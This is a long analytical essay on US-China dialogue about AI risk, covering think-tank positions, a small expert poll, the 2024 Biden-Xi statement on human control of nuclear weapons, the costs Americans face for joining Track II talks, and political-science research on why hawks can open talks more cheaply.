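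Information can flow in both directions when the two countries talk, and some former officials think Washington would benefit from this. Jeannette Chu was the senior export control attaché at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) describes an event at which Chu said that talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", including its successes and failures. She asked why Americans would want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

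That view of Beijing is not sentimental, but it assumes that the Americans in the room will learn more than they reveal, which depends on whom China sends. A diplomat reading out a protest about chips won't give away much about Chinese laboratories. Even so, the Americans in Geneva learned something about Beijing's priorities, as Jerome Wiesner had learned about Soviet interest in a test ban at the Pugwash meeting in Moscow.

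A Chinese hawk who thinks the Americans come to spy could also cite Chu's remark as good evidence. Both governments presumably know this and brief their delegations accordingly, which limits what either side can learn.

### Two sceptics who would still talk

McGuire and the R Street Institute, a free-market policy institute in Washington, both accept talks with China, though McGuire wants a "maximum pressure" campaign against China's AI industry and R Street warns Americans not to sign anything with Beijing.

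R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published the week before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, calls a dialogue "welcome news". It recommends discussing shared concerns, setting up crisis channels and building consensus on military AI, with the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington as its model. It warns that useful conversation could drift into binding limits that Americans obey and China doesn't. It also objects to Bessent's leading role, because finance officials may be tempted to negotiate technical commitments that look good at the end of a summit.

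R Street bases its warning on two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. Japan announced its withdrawal in 1934 and began building freely, leaving the other signatories with navies designed around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the second treaty, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. Gordon Chang also cited the convention in 2023 to argue against AI talks.

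Neither example damages the case for talking to China as much as it seems to. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty openly and gave the required notice. By 1934 the United States had not built up to its limits in several classes of ship, so tight budgets had restrained its navy too. Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention was a serious danger, but the convention had not made the United States give up a programme it wanted to keep. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, more than two years before the convention, because he thought the country didn't need them.

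R Street's argument is stronger when it turns to AI itself. Inspectors could measure a battleship, but counting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, gives only a poor idea of what it can do. An outsider would therefore struggle to tell whether a laboratory was obeying a treaty. Some treaty advocates want governments to declare their computing power instead, which is easier to count because it requires chips, buildings and electricity. Kimmel doubts that China would agree to that much openness.

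McGuire does want an agreement eventually, and he considers three ways to get one. Washington could loosen chip controls and hope that a stronger China would behave well. It could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing, as the Cuban missile crisis frightened Moscow and Washington into a hotline and a limited test ban in 1963. Or it could tighten the controls until the American lead grew from eight months to 18 or 24. McGuire prefers the third option. He expects that a China far behind would welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would comply for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating.

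McGuire's own evidence makes this doubtful. China spent decades far behind the United States in nuclear weapons and, as he says, refused serious arms control throughout. Kimmel thinks China is now racing for nuclear parity because it doesn't want to negotiate from a weaker position, and he sees the AI race the same way. If Kimmel is right, a wider gap could make Beijing build faster and talk less. McGuire also says nobody could verify an agreement today, so his plan depends on future models being able to detect violations that inspectors can't.

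MacCarthy and Schonander criticise McGuire for treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation. That is unfair to his advice for 2026, which was that Trump should not seek a safety agreement in Beijing and should keep any dialogue narrow. In the near term, all three would have officials meet to discuss specific dangers and leave chips out of the talks.

R Street, McGuire and the Center for American Progress disagree about what should follow talks with China. R Street would never accept enforceable limits on American AI. McGuire would, once the United States is much further ahead. The Center for American Progress wants officials to start exploring now how to slow development. They also disagree about whether tighter chip controls would make China more willing to compromise. Americans are usually called naive for meeting with Chinese officials, but neither dispute is about whether they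 should.

### Kimmel's poll

For his September 2026 article, Kimmel asked 13 people to rate 12 possible topics for official talks on AI safety. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six worked on Track II talks or AI safety. Respondents scored each topic from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that official talks could make meaningful progress) and for value (its importance in reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

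Both groups generally thought the topics were valuable. But the former officials put only two of the twelve above 50 per cent for feasibility:

- **Nuclear risk**, on which Biden and Xi had already made a statement.
- **Repairing open source software**, by using new AI models to find flaws in freely shared code that both countries depend on.

The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic, and also considered the topics more urgent.

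Four topics ranked highest when Kimmel combined feasibility and value: the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. Three of the four had fallen below the officials' halfway mark for feasibility, so they ranked highly largely because of high scores for value or the optimism of the Track II group. Kimmel recommends starting with weapons risks because specialists can discuss them technically and the two governments' interests mostly coincide.

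Thirteen people are too small a sample to show what former officials or AI safety experts in general believe. If one of the seven officials had given a topic a 4 instead of a 2, the officials' average would have risen by almost 0.3 points, which could easily move the topic past the midpoint of a five-point scale. "Fifty per cent" presumably refers to that midpoint, not to a forecast that talks would succeed half the time.

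How the participants were chosen matters as much as how many there were. Kimmel recruited the officials from his own professional contacts and the Track II group through contacts and referrals, so members of each group may know one another and think alike. All the officials had also agreed to negotiate with China at some point, and a hawk who had always refused would probably have given lower scores.

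Naivety among Track II participants could explain the gap between the groups, but so could other factors. People who expect nothing from unofficial talks are unlikely to spend years on them. The officials may have been judging the prospects for AI talks by trade or military talks that failed for unrelated reasons, and the Track II group may know more about how Chinese scientists see the dangers. Only the results of actual talks could show which group judged better.

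The poll does show that some people with long experience of disappointing negotiations think most of these topics have poor prospects but are still important enough to discuss. Kimmel shares this view. One proposal, Plan A, is a scenario in which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. Kimmel calls it "wide-eyed" and considers treaties unlikely in the near term, but he still wants officials to start exchanging information about incidents.

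### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi reached the clearest official result so far when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary also included the point about nuclear weapons.

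Biden gave up very little when he and Xi agreed not to give AI control over nuclear weapons. The rule was already American policy, and he didn't relax any export controls in return. Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Jake Sullivan said neither country had been about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons, and that he called the principle "a good place to start". The White House acknowledged that the two sides still disagreed about export controls.

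China moved further, at least in public. Sullivan said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made such a statement together, and the United States Institute of Peace described it as China's first such statement. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, because each had its own reasons for the policy. If so, Beijing conceded a public commitment without changing its plans.

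The statement doesn't define "human control" or provide any way to verify it. Under it, either country could use AI to detect incoming missiles, choose targets and recommend a launch, as long as a person gave the order. A hurried commander might just follow the AI's recommendation.

An American would be naive to treat the statement as proof of how China runs its nuclear forces, but Sullivan described it much more modestly. The statement gives Washington words to quote if China ever appears to abandon the principle. Chinese state television repeated the commitment in October 2026, which at least suggests that Beijing hasn't disowned it.

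McGuire thinks the statement was sensible but can't serve as a template. He doubts that the two countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field. His prediction has held up fairly well so far, although the Shenzhen understanding seems to contradict it, since Bessent described it as covering all major military operations. The pledge to keep a human "involved" need not mean giving up much, and Xinhua didn't mention it, which makes it weaker still.

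### If China cheats from the first day

Some forms of engagement would be worthwhile even if American officials assumed that China would cheat from the first day. These include an incident channel, provided that nobody depended on it, the nuclear statement, and a meeting at which the Americans mostly asked questions. The charge of naivety doesn't fit any of these, because none of them depends on China being honest.

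The charge of naivety does fit an unverified pause in AI development. If the United States stopped training new models for six months and China secretly carried on, McGuire's eight-month American lead could shrink to about two. Accepting such a deal on Beijing's word would be naive, as would selling China advanced chips in return for a promise about safety. Discussing a pause is different, and the Center for American Progress wants officials to ask whether China is open to one without proposing that the United States stop alone. R Street's worry about drift is fair, but the official AI talks since 2023 have not yet limited what American companies may build.

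Sharing safety research is harder to judge. The Center for American Progress wants both countries to publish their research on aligning and controlling models. It argues that Americans might benefit even if only they published, because Chinese developers could use the research to make their models safer. That argument isn't naive about Beijing, since it doesn't assume that China will reciprocate. The center also says that such research gives no lasting competitive advantage, but this may be wrong, because alignment also makes a model a better product. The risk of sharing depends on which details Americans disclose, and rules against leaking technical knowledge can reduce it.

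Participants in Track II talks can't accept a pause in AI development or license chip exports. To show that they are naive, a critic has to look at what they tell their Chinese counterparts and what they ask Washington to do afterward.

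## What does it cost an American to take part?

Critics can attack an American for talking to China and never check what the person said there, so taking part may harm even people who aren't naive. However, there is no public record of anyone losing a government post, a security clearance or a grant for discussing AI risk with Chinese counterparts. The documented harm so far is public criticism, some of it abusive.

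Heavier costs are possible, and the evidence for them comes in four grades:

- **Documented:** an identifiable person has paid the cost because of AI talks with China.
- **Testimony:** participants in AI talks have described the cost themselves.
- **Similar group:** people in a comparable position, such as scientists who work with Chinese universities, have paid it.
- **Inference:** there is a reason to expect the cost but no known example.

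The table gives the best evidence for each consequence of taking part. For elected politicians, losing a post means losing an election, and losing funding means losing campaign money.

| | Public attack | Congressional inquiry | Lost post or clearance | Lost funding | Suspicion by ancestry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Serving officials** | Documented | Inference | Similar group | Does not apply | Inference |
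| **Elected politicians** | Documented | Inference | Inference | Inference | Inference |
| **Retired officials** | Testimony | Inference | Inference | Inference | Inference |
| **University researchers** | Inference | Similar group | Similar group | Similar group | Similar group |
| **Company staff** | Inference | Similar group | Inference | Inference | Inference |

### People in government

Serving officials attend talks because they are instructed to, so their superiors share any blame. Most criticism of these officials has been about competence. R Street objected to Bessent's leading role in the 2026 talks. Ryan Hass, who supports talks, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" on the Brookings podcast, but neither he nor R Street questioned anyone's loyalty.

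The worst precedent for officials is the dismissal of John Service and John Paton Davies seventy years ago, but that was over wartime dispatches, not for attending a meeting. The officials who briefed reporters anonymously before the Geneva meeting may have been worried about their careers, but Washington officials also speak anonymously about routine business.

Taking part in Track II meetings does not appear to have hurt Sarah Beran's career. She was the top China official on Biden's National Security Council after Beijing cut off military talks in 2022. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), she recalled using Track II meetings to float ideas for restoring those talks before negotiating through official channels. By September 2026 she was about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. That job suits someone with her contacts, so her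 selection is weak evidence of whether a more hawkish administration would appoint her.

Among elected politicians, Sanders is the one documented as having been publicly attacked for taking part. He won a six-year term in 2024, so he hasn't faced voters since hosting his Chinese guests. Leading the Future, an industry-backed network, could also spend against a senator who wanted a joint slowdown with China.

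Other legislators have asked for cooperation in politically safer ways. On 24 September 2026 the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, announced a letter urging Trump to coordinate more closely with China on AI safety, including testing and incident reporting. Tom Suozzi, a New York Democrat, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, sent it with the caucus's AI working group less than six weeks before the midterm elections, so they evidently didn't think it would ruin them politically. But they also asked for clear consequences for AI-enabled cyber activity against American infrastructure, and Trump was already meeting Xi.

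### Two interviews about a meeting in Thailand

American and Chinese experts met in Thailand for a Track II dialogue on military AI at about the time of the Geneva talks in May 2024. Shortly before the meeting, DefenseScoop interviewed two of the Americans separately for *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, spoke under his own name, but the other, a former senior US official, would speak only anonymously. Both had joined the dialogue after leaving government.

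The former official described an exercise in which a weapon from one invented country hit a plane from another and killed the pilot. An algorithm had made the mistake, but the participants quickly saw that nobody would believe this. The Chinese side had preferred to discuss broad principles, and the official thought the exercise persuaded them to get into details. In Thailand the Americans hoped to finish guidelines for testing military AI, including standards for investigating an accident when neither country would let the other run the inquiry.

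The meetings could also be unpleasant. During one discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested that a 75 per cent safety level would be enough. When the Americans objected, he asked whether the consequence would be "one dead American". The former official thought the participant might have been joking.

Both Americans acknowledged that people had criticised them for taking part. Shanahan said he "understands completely" why many are more pessimistic about unofficial talks, and that he could be cynical himself. But he thought the subject was too important not to try, and said he walked into every meeting "with my eyes wide open".

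The former official assumed that somebody at each meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and didn't mind, because the Americans wanted to "impart information" and a report sent through Chinese intelligence would deliver it faster. That might not reassure a counterintelligence officer, since spies can also collect things the Americans never meant to share. But the team had met Pentagon officials before leaving and planned to see them again afterwards, so the Pentagon had a chance to object.

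These interviews are the best first-person evidence that participants in AI talks face criticism, but they don't show that participants suffer anything worse. Neither American named a critic or described losing anything. The burden Shanahan mentioned was the demand on his time, and he said he already had "plenty on my plate". In March 2026 he was an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, and was still discussing Track II on a podcast, according to CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026).

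Anonymity alone is poor evidence of fear. DefenseScoop gives no reason for the other official's anonymity, but both interviewees asked it to hold the story until the meeting was over, to "protect the process", and the same concern could explain a wish to stay unnamed. The former official also relied on briefing old colleagues "over a beer", who might say less if the official were named in the press. Publicity would also weaken the deniability that governments want from Track II. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that people can discuss sensitive issues more candidly when they don't have to reach a public consensus.

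### Many participants use their names

Some Americans who join talks with China publicize their involvement, so they probably don't expect to lose their jobs over it. Sacks told NPR that she had joined several Track II discussions of AI in Shanghai and Beijing that summer. Shanahan claimed some credit for the leaders' 2024 nuclear statement, saying that years of quiet dialogue had made it possible. Scott Singer's biography at the Carnegie Endowment mentions that he convenes such talks. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the delegates to the October 2025 meeting in Beijing, even though the meeting was off the record.

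Steven Kelly, Mark Beall and Karson Elmgren, who work for three different American policy organisations, also flew to China around the time of the Sanders panel to discuss loss of control. They soon published an account of the trip, *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), in which they wrote that they had gone as researchers and policy practitioners, not government representatives, and had "made the American case" about the danger. That phrase presents the trip as advocacy for the United States, which is a sensible precaution when hawks are likely to read the account.

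A retired official may still need a security clearance for consulting work, and clearance holders generally have to report unofficial foreign travel and many foreign contacts. A trip to Beijing therefore means filling out paperwork and possibly answering questions. Some people probably avoid the trip for this reason, but there is no known case of the government revoking a clearance over AI talks.

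The arrest of Ashley Tellis in October 2025 may look like a consequence of engaging China on AI risk. Tellis advised the State Department, worked as a Pentagon contractor, held a top secret clearance and was a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors accused him of keeping classified documents at home. ClearanceJobs reported that their complaint also described conversations with Chinese officials that touched on AI. Carnegie placed him on administrative leave, according to the Washington Examiner's *Foreign State Department adviser who met China officials*.

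But prosecutors charged Tellis over documents, not for talking to Chinese officials. By early May 2026 a federal judge had dismissed the case because prosecutors had used the wrong legal provision, according to Telangana Today's *Indian-American expert Ashley Tellis espionage case dismissed by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors could still charge him under a different one. Someone in Track II might worry about how contact with Chinese officials appears in such a complaint, where prosecutors noted a "red gift bag" that Tellis received from the officials.

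### Letters from Congress

The congressional letters closest to the subject of AI talks concern grants and commercial products. In the 2023–24 Congress, House Republicans asked the University of California, Los Angeles, and two federal agencies for documents about grants to Song-Chun Zhu, an AI scientist who had since left the university for Peking University. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C, China Select Committees Launch Inquiry into Taxpayer Funding Streams* said that he had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. The committees wanted to know how federal money had reached him, not whether Americans should discuss AI risk with people like him.

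In April 2026, two House committees wrote to the chief executives of Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, about their use of Chinese AI models. The committees also asked for details of any communications with the models' providers, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). A safety researcher at an American AI company who compared test results with a laboratory in Shanghai would produce similar emails. But comparing safety tests does not make anyone dependent on Chinese software, and the committees' stated worry was such dependence across the American economy, government and defence industry, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*.

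Other requests in 2026 targeted opponents of data centres. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, urged the Justice Department to investigate an alleged China-linked campaign against American AI infrastructure (Nomani, 2026, *Sen Tom Cotton urges DOJ to probe Chinese bid*). In September two House Republicans, Jason Smith and John Moolenaar, accused the Communist Party of exploiting tax-exempt American organisations for such a campaign and wanted the tax authorities to investigate (Nomani and Mizell, 2026, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race*). Many institutions that host Track II talks are also tax-exempt, so their lawyers have reason to pay attention, although neither request was about the talks.

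Moolenaar chairs the House Select Committee on China, which looks for Chinese ties in unlikely places. In July it asked the owner of Washington's professional hockey and basketball teams about a partnership with the Chinese company Alibaba. No letter from the committee about AI risk dialogues has become public. That is modest evidence that it doesn't consider the dialogues a priority, though it could have asked about them privately.

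AI companies also have reasons to watch employees' Chinese contacts. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, told Defense One (2026) that the United States had "a lot of work to do" on counterintelligence, and described Chinese efforts to place spies in American firms. A company that took this advice might refuse to let staff attend a workshop in Beijing, even if it valued the discussion. Employees with relatives in China would probably face the most questions, though this is an inference.

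### Scientists of Chinese descent

The best numbers on suspicion based on ancestry come from universities. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage that mostly pursued academic scientists of Chinese origin for failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2023) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted some two dozen.

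Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was arrested in January 2021. His laboratory then closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later, but by then he had lost a year's work.

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 per cent didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 65 per cent worried about collaborating with China and 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying again. Among the 445 respondents who intended to avoid applying, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66 per cent thought their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. Faculty in engineering and computer science, the fields closest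 to AI, were more likely than others to consider avoiding grants.

These figures probably overstate the fear. The researchers ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, an advocacy group founded in response to Chen's case, and people chose whether to answer. Xie and colleagues warn that self-selection and a wish to give the expected answer could exaggerate the China Initiative's effects, although two similar surveys produced consistent results. The answers also describe feelings and intentions, and some people who think about avoiding grants will apply anyway.

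The survey results apply only partly to AI talks. Most respondents who didn't feel safe cited government investigations, which usually began with federal grant disclosures, and a two-day workshop on AI risk doesn't have to involve a federal grant. The Justice Department also dropped the China Initiative's name in early 2022, though critics said much of the work continued. But a scientist who has seen a colleague arrested over paperwork may not trust officials to distinguish a safety workshop from a research partnership. White participants have less reason to worry about this.

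Some scientists lost research funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, spent six years investigating unreported foreign ties among its grant holders. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* found that scholars who had collaborated with China published less in the life sciences after the investigations began. The paper also draws on interviews with 12 scientists, about half of Chinese heritage. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, and two had lost access to NIH funding for several years as a direct result of the investigations.

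The NIH's director, Monica Bertagnolli, later acknowledged the "unintended consequences of creating a difficult climate" for Asian American researchers, as quoted in *Pandora's Box*. Twelve interviews are too few to estimate how common such losses were. Most AI researchers don't depend on the NIH, though a biologist who studies how AI could help someone make a pathogen may well.

### China specialists

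University specialists on China do work closer to that of Track II participants, but the best survey of them mainly measures the trouble they have with Beijing. Rory Truex writes in *Researching China in Hard Times* (2024) that in spring 2018 he and Sheena Greitens surveyed 562 social scientists who study China. In *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars*, they reported that about 9 per cent had been "invited to tea", a euphemism for questioning by the Chinese authorities. About 26 per cent of those who used archives had been refused access, and 5 per cent had had trouble getting a visa.

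Americans who take part in AI talks also face pressure from the Chinese government. Someone who needs a visa for the next meeting has a reason to criticise Beijing less, and hawks can fairly point this out.

These specialists do face American pressure, but it is harder to count. *Clouded Vision*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), attributes part of scholars' difficulty in studying China to growing pressure from American policy circles and society. USCET (2026), a working group report from the US-China Education Trust, found that study in China is under severe pressure from both sides. The trust's guide for travellers, *Academic Travel*, says that institutions have stronger incentives to manage "reputational exposure" even without explicit restrictions. A university could therefore discourage a professor from attending AI talks without forbidding it.

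In *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed American foreign policy professionals, who matter more here because many people who might join Track II talks belong to this profession. They cite the journalist Fareed Zakaria, who compared the House China committee's first hearing to the 1950s and called Washington's consensus on China "a classic example of groupthink". But the survey was about attitudes to China in general, and fear of looking soft on trade or Taiwan may not carry over to a meeting about stopping bioterrorists.

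*Teaching Chinese Politics in the New Cold War* surveyed a narrower group, 510 faculty members who taught Chinese or East Asian politics at American colleges, and received 169 responses in summer 2022. People with a bad experience may have been more likely to respond. Respondents' difficulties also included protecting students living in China, which has no close equivalent in AI talks.

*Breaking the Ice*, a better-known 2023 report on scholarly exchange, draws on experience instead of survey data. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and Wang Jisi of Peking University wrote it after visiting each other's countries during the pandemic. Their project included three visits in 2022, according to CSIS's *U.S.-China Scholarly Exchange*. They argued that lost contact had created echo chambers that made relations worse. A follow-up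 volume of 27 essays, CSIS's *U.S.-China Scholarly Recoupling*, blamed "over-securitization", the habit of treating everything as a security matter, for stifling research.

Both reports describe a loss to the two countries, but they don't measure what individual Americans lost by taking part. Pandemic travel rules also kept many people at home, regardless of opinion in Washington. Kennedy kept working on the subject. In September 2026 he was still at CSIS and involved in a Track II dialogue on economics that included AI.

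### The people who stay away

There is little record of people who were deterred from taking part, because they usually stay away before they suffer any consequences that could be recorded. A retired general who fears questions at a future confirmation hearing can tell the organisers that the dates don't suit. A company can decline without giving a reason, and a president's staff can drop a name from a list of candidates before the Senate sees it. The organisers may suspect the reason, but they rarely publish lists of people who declined. Interviews with participants reach only those who decided the risk was worth taking.

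In May 2026, Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* quoted a speaker as saying it had become "increasingly difficult" to get senior Western figures to engage directly with China on AI. The speaker thought a positive signal from the Beijing summit could help, which suggests that the political climate was part of the problem. But some of these figures may have been busy, afraid of detention in China, or convinced that the meetings were useless.

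Organisers could learn more by recording whom they invite, who refuses and why, and by offering the same people a meeting with Chinese experts in Geneva or Singapore. If people who turned down a meeting in Beijing accepted one in Singapore, fear of travelling to China would be the more likely explanation. If they refused both but attended similar meetings with Europeans, organisers would have more reason to suspect that contact with Chinese experts put them off.

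## Why can some politicians open talks with Beijing at less cost than others?

A professor who expects trouble can turn down an invitation to Beijing, but a president or Treasury secretary who wants something from China has to deal with its government in public. Some of them face far less criticism for it than others. In April 2026, Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for inviting two Chinese scholars to a panel. In May, Bessent announced that Washington would hold talks about AI with the Chinese government itself, and the senators who commented were much gentler with him than Sanders's critics had been with Sanders.

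One possible reason is the hawk's advantage, the idea that a leader known as tough on a rival suffers less political damage for talking to it. The usual example is Richard Nixon, who built his career on anti-communism and then visited Beijing in 1972. Research on the idea reaches more qualified conclusions than the proverb "Only Nixon could go to China" suggests.

### Why a hawk's word counts for more

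Governments know more than voters do about whether a rival is ready to deal. *When Does It Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1998) models what voters can infer in that position. They can't see the intelligence reports and don't know exactly how ideological their leaders are, but they can see who is making the proposal. A politician who has always wanted talks may propose them because of the situation or out of personal preference. Preference is an unlikely explanation when the politician dislikes talks, so voters have more reason to think the situation calls for them. Support for a policy therefore depends on who proposes it.

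*When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi 1995), an earlier version of the paper, illustrates this with Israel. Israelis disagreed about how much land to give up for peace, but nearly all of them would have been willing to give up more if a lasting peace had been more likely. Prime Minister Menachem Begin had spent ten years opposing trades of land for peace before he returned the Sinai Peninsula to Egypt. His change of mind gave Israelis evidence about the odds of a lasting peace that a lifelong supporter of such trades could not have given them.

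Cukierman and Tommasi limit the argument to large, rare policy changes for which the leader needs a majority's approval and whose results come too late for voters to judge by them. They also find that moderate policies tend to come from the party that likes them, while extreme ones are more likely to come from the party that doesn't. Opening relations with Communist China after two decades of hostility was a huge reversal, but a meeting about AI incidents is a small step, and their model gives little reason to think that only a hawk could take it.

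In 2005, the political scientist Kenneth Schultz applied similar reasoning to peace overtures between rival states. Goldfien (2025), who reviews and extends this research in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, credits Schultz with a second reason for hawks' advantage. A hawk who tries diplomacy moves toward the political centre, where there are votes to win, while a dove who tries it appears not to have moved.

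An example with invented numbers shows how strong the first effect can be. Suppose voters see a 40 per cent chance that talks with Beijing would be wise and have a rough idea of how each kind of politician behaves.

| | Proposes talks when they are wise | Proposes talks when they are unwise | Voters' estimate after hearing the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 80% | 5% | 91% |
| **Dove** | 95% | 70% | 48% |

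In 100 such situations, talks would be wise in 40 and unwise in 60. The hawk would propose talks in 32 of the 40 wise cases and 3 of the 60 unwise ones, so 32 of the hawk's 35 proposals, about 91 per cent, would be wise. The dove would propose talks in 38 of the wise cases and 42 of the unwise ones, so 38 of the dove's 80 proposals, about 48 per cent, would be wise.

The dove's proposal still counts slightly in favour of talks, since it raises the estimate from 40 per cent to 48. The increase is small because voters expected the dove to propose talks anyway. The dove can also be the better guide at times. A country that waited for the hawk would avoid nearly all the unwise talks but miss eight of the 40 wise ones, while one that followed the dove would miss only two.

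The hawk's advantage in this example depends on voters thinking that the hawk would propose unwise talks only 5 per cent of the time. If they suspected that the hawk wanted a summit for the photographs, or a trade deal before an election, they might raise that figure to 40 per cent. Their estimate after hearing the proposal would then be 57 per cent, not much better than the dove's. So a tough reputation isn't enough unless voters also believe that the politician has no other reason to want the meeting.

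### An experiment about China

Historical cases can't settle whether voters reason this way, because hawks and doves choose different moments to make peace. Mattes and Weeks used survey experiments instead in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). They surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 Americans in April and May 2017, according to their summary of the research (Mattes and Weeks 2018).

Respondents read about a fictional President Richards, in office in 2027 during great tension with China over the Arctic. The researchers randomly described him as a hawk or a dove and, separately, as a Democrat or a Republican. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops and cancelled military exercises in the Arctic, and the other half that he had left things as they were. All of them said whether they approved of how he was doing his job.

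Compared with doing nothing, ordering the withdrawal raised disapproval of the dove by 35 percentage points and of the hawk by 12. Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China had taken advantage of the gesture, both presidents lost support, and the dove lost significantly more. If China had responded in a friendly way, the hawk gained approval, but the dove still faced a penalty even though the policy had worked.

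Follow-up questions supported both reasons theorists had proposed. Respondents were more confident that conciliation served the national interest when it came from a hawk, and more inclined to see a conciliatory hawk as a moderate. Mattes and Weeks applied their findings to Donald Trump's first meeting with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, and suggested that Trump would suffer less politically from a failed summit than a dove such as Bernie Sanders would.

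The experiment is unusually close to this subject because the rival was China, but it had nothing to do with AI. President Richards also went much further than talking by pulling troops out of a disputed region, which is clearly a concession. Respondents might have minded a meeting much less, and a hawkish reputation would then have less of a penalty to reduce. The survey also left out the public criticism a real president would face from opponents.

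Joshua Kertzer of Harvard University and four colleagues reported in 2023 that survey experiments give similar results whether or not the situation is openly hypothetical, but that adding detail about the context shrinks the effects. A real dispute comes with a great deal of detail, so the real effect may be smaller than 23 points.

In *Do Partisan Types Stop at the Water's Edge?* (2021), Kertzer, Deborah Jordan Brooks and Stephen Brooks tested the related assumption that Americans hold clear stereotypes about how each party behaves abroad. Two national survey experiments showed that these stereotypes varied by issue and were generally weaker and less distinct in foreign affairs. This is compatible with the findings of Mattes and Weeks, who told respondents whether the president was a hawk, but it suggests that being a Republican isn't enough to get the full benefit. Voters also have to know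 something about the particular politician, and most Americans have probably never thought about whether Scott Bessent is a hawk.

Politicians can also misjudge what voters will punish. Kertzer and other colleagues compared 4,852 foreign policy professionals with 13,687 members of the public in paired surveys from 2004 to 2024. The professionals consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. This is only indirect evidence, because isolationism isn't the same as hostility to China, but officials who avoid AI talks for fear of voters may be overestimating voters' opposition.

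### What Obama paid for a treaty

Doves sometimes reach agreements with rivals. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz argue in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that the useful question is how much doves must give up politically to do so. They suggest that Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 election to Nixon, could also have gone to China but would have had to give up more than Nixon did.

Their study combines a mathematical model with four arms control treaties. In the model, each politician weighs spending at home against a contest with a foreign rival:

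*value = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)*

Here *m* is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, *f* is the rival's share, and *g* is how much the politician cares about the contest, so a more hawkish politician has a higher *g*. If both countries spend 10 per cent, a president with a *g* of 0.4 would be content with that level, while one with a *g* of 0.225 would prefer 5 per cent even if the rival cut nothing. The second president would sign a treaty to halve military spending whether or not the other side planned to cheat, so senators can't tell from the signature whether the treaty is safe.

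The dovish president can get round this by winning over a hawkish senator who specialises in defence and knows the facts. Such a senator will want a concession in return, usually more military spending in an area the treaty doesn't cover. Even when everyone knows about the concession, other senators can still learn something from the endorsement and from the size of the concession, because a hawk would demand much more to endorse a dangerous treaty than a safe one.

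Nixon had to concede little for his two 1972 agreements with Moscow, which the Senate approved by 88 votes to 2. He promised the military a new submarine and a new bomber, but Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later said these were things the administration was "determined to do anyway". When Jimmy Carter signed a successor treaty in 1979, Senator Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, compared it to Munich. Senator Sam Nunn, another Democrat, wanted military spending to rise by 4 or 5 per cent a year in real terms, rather than the 3 per cent Carter had requested. Carter had agreed to about 4 per cent by the time the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, after which he gave up on the treaty.

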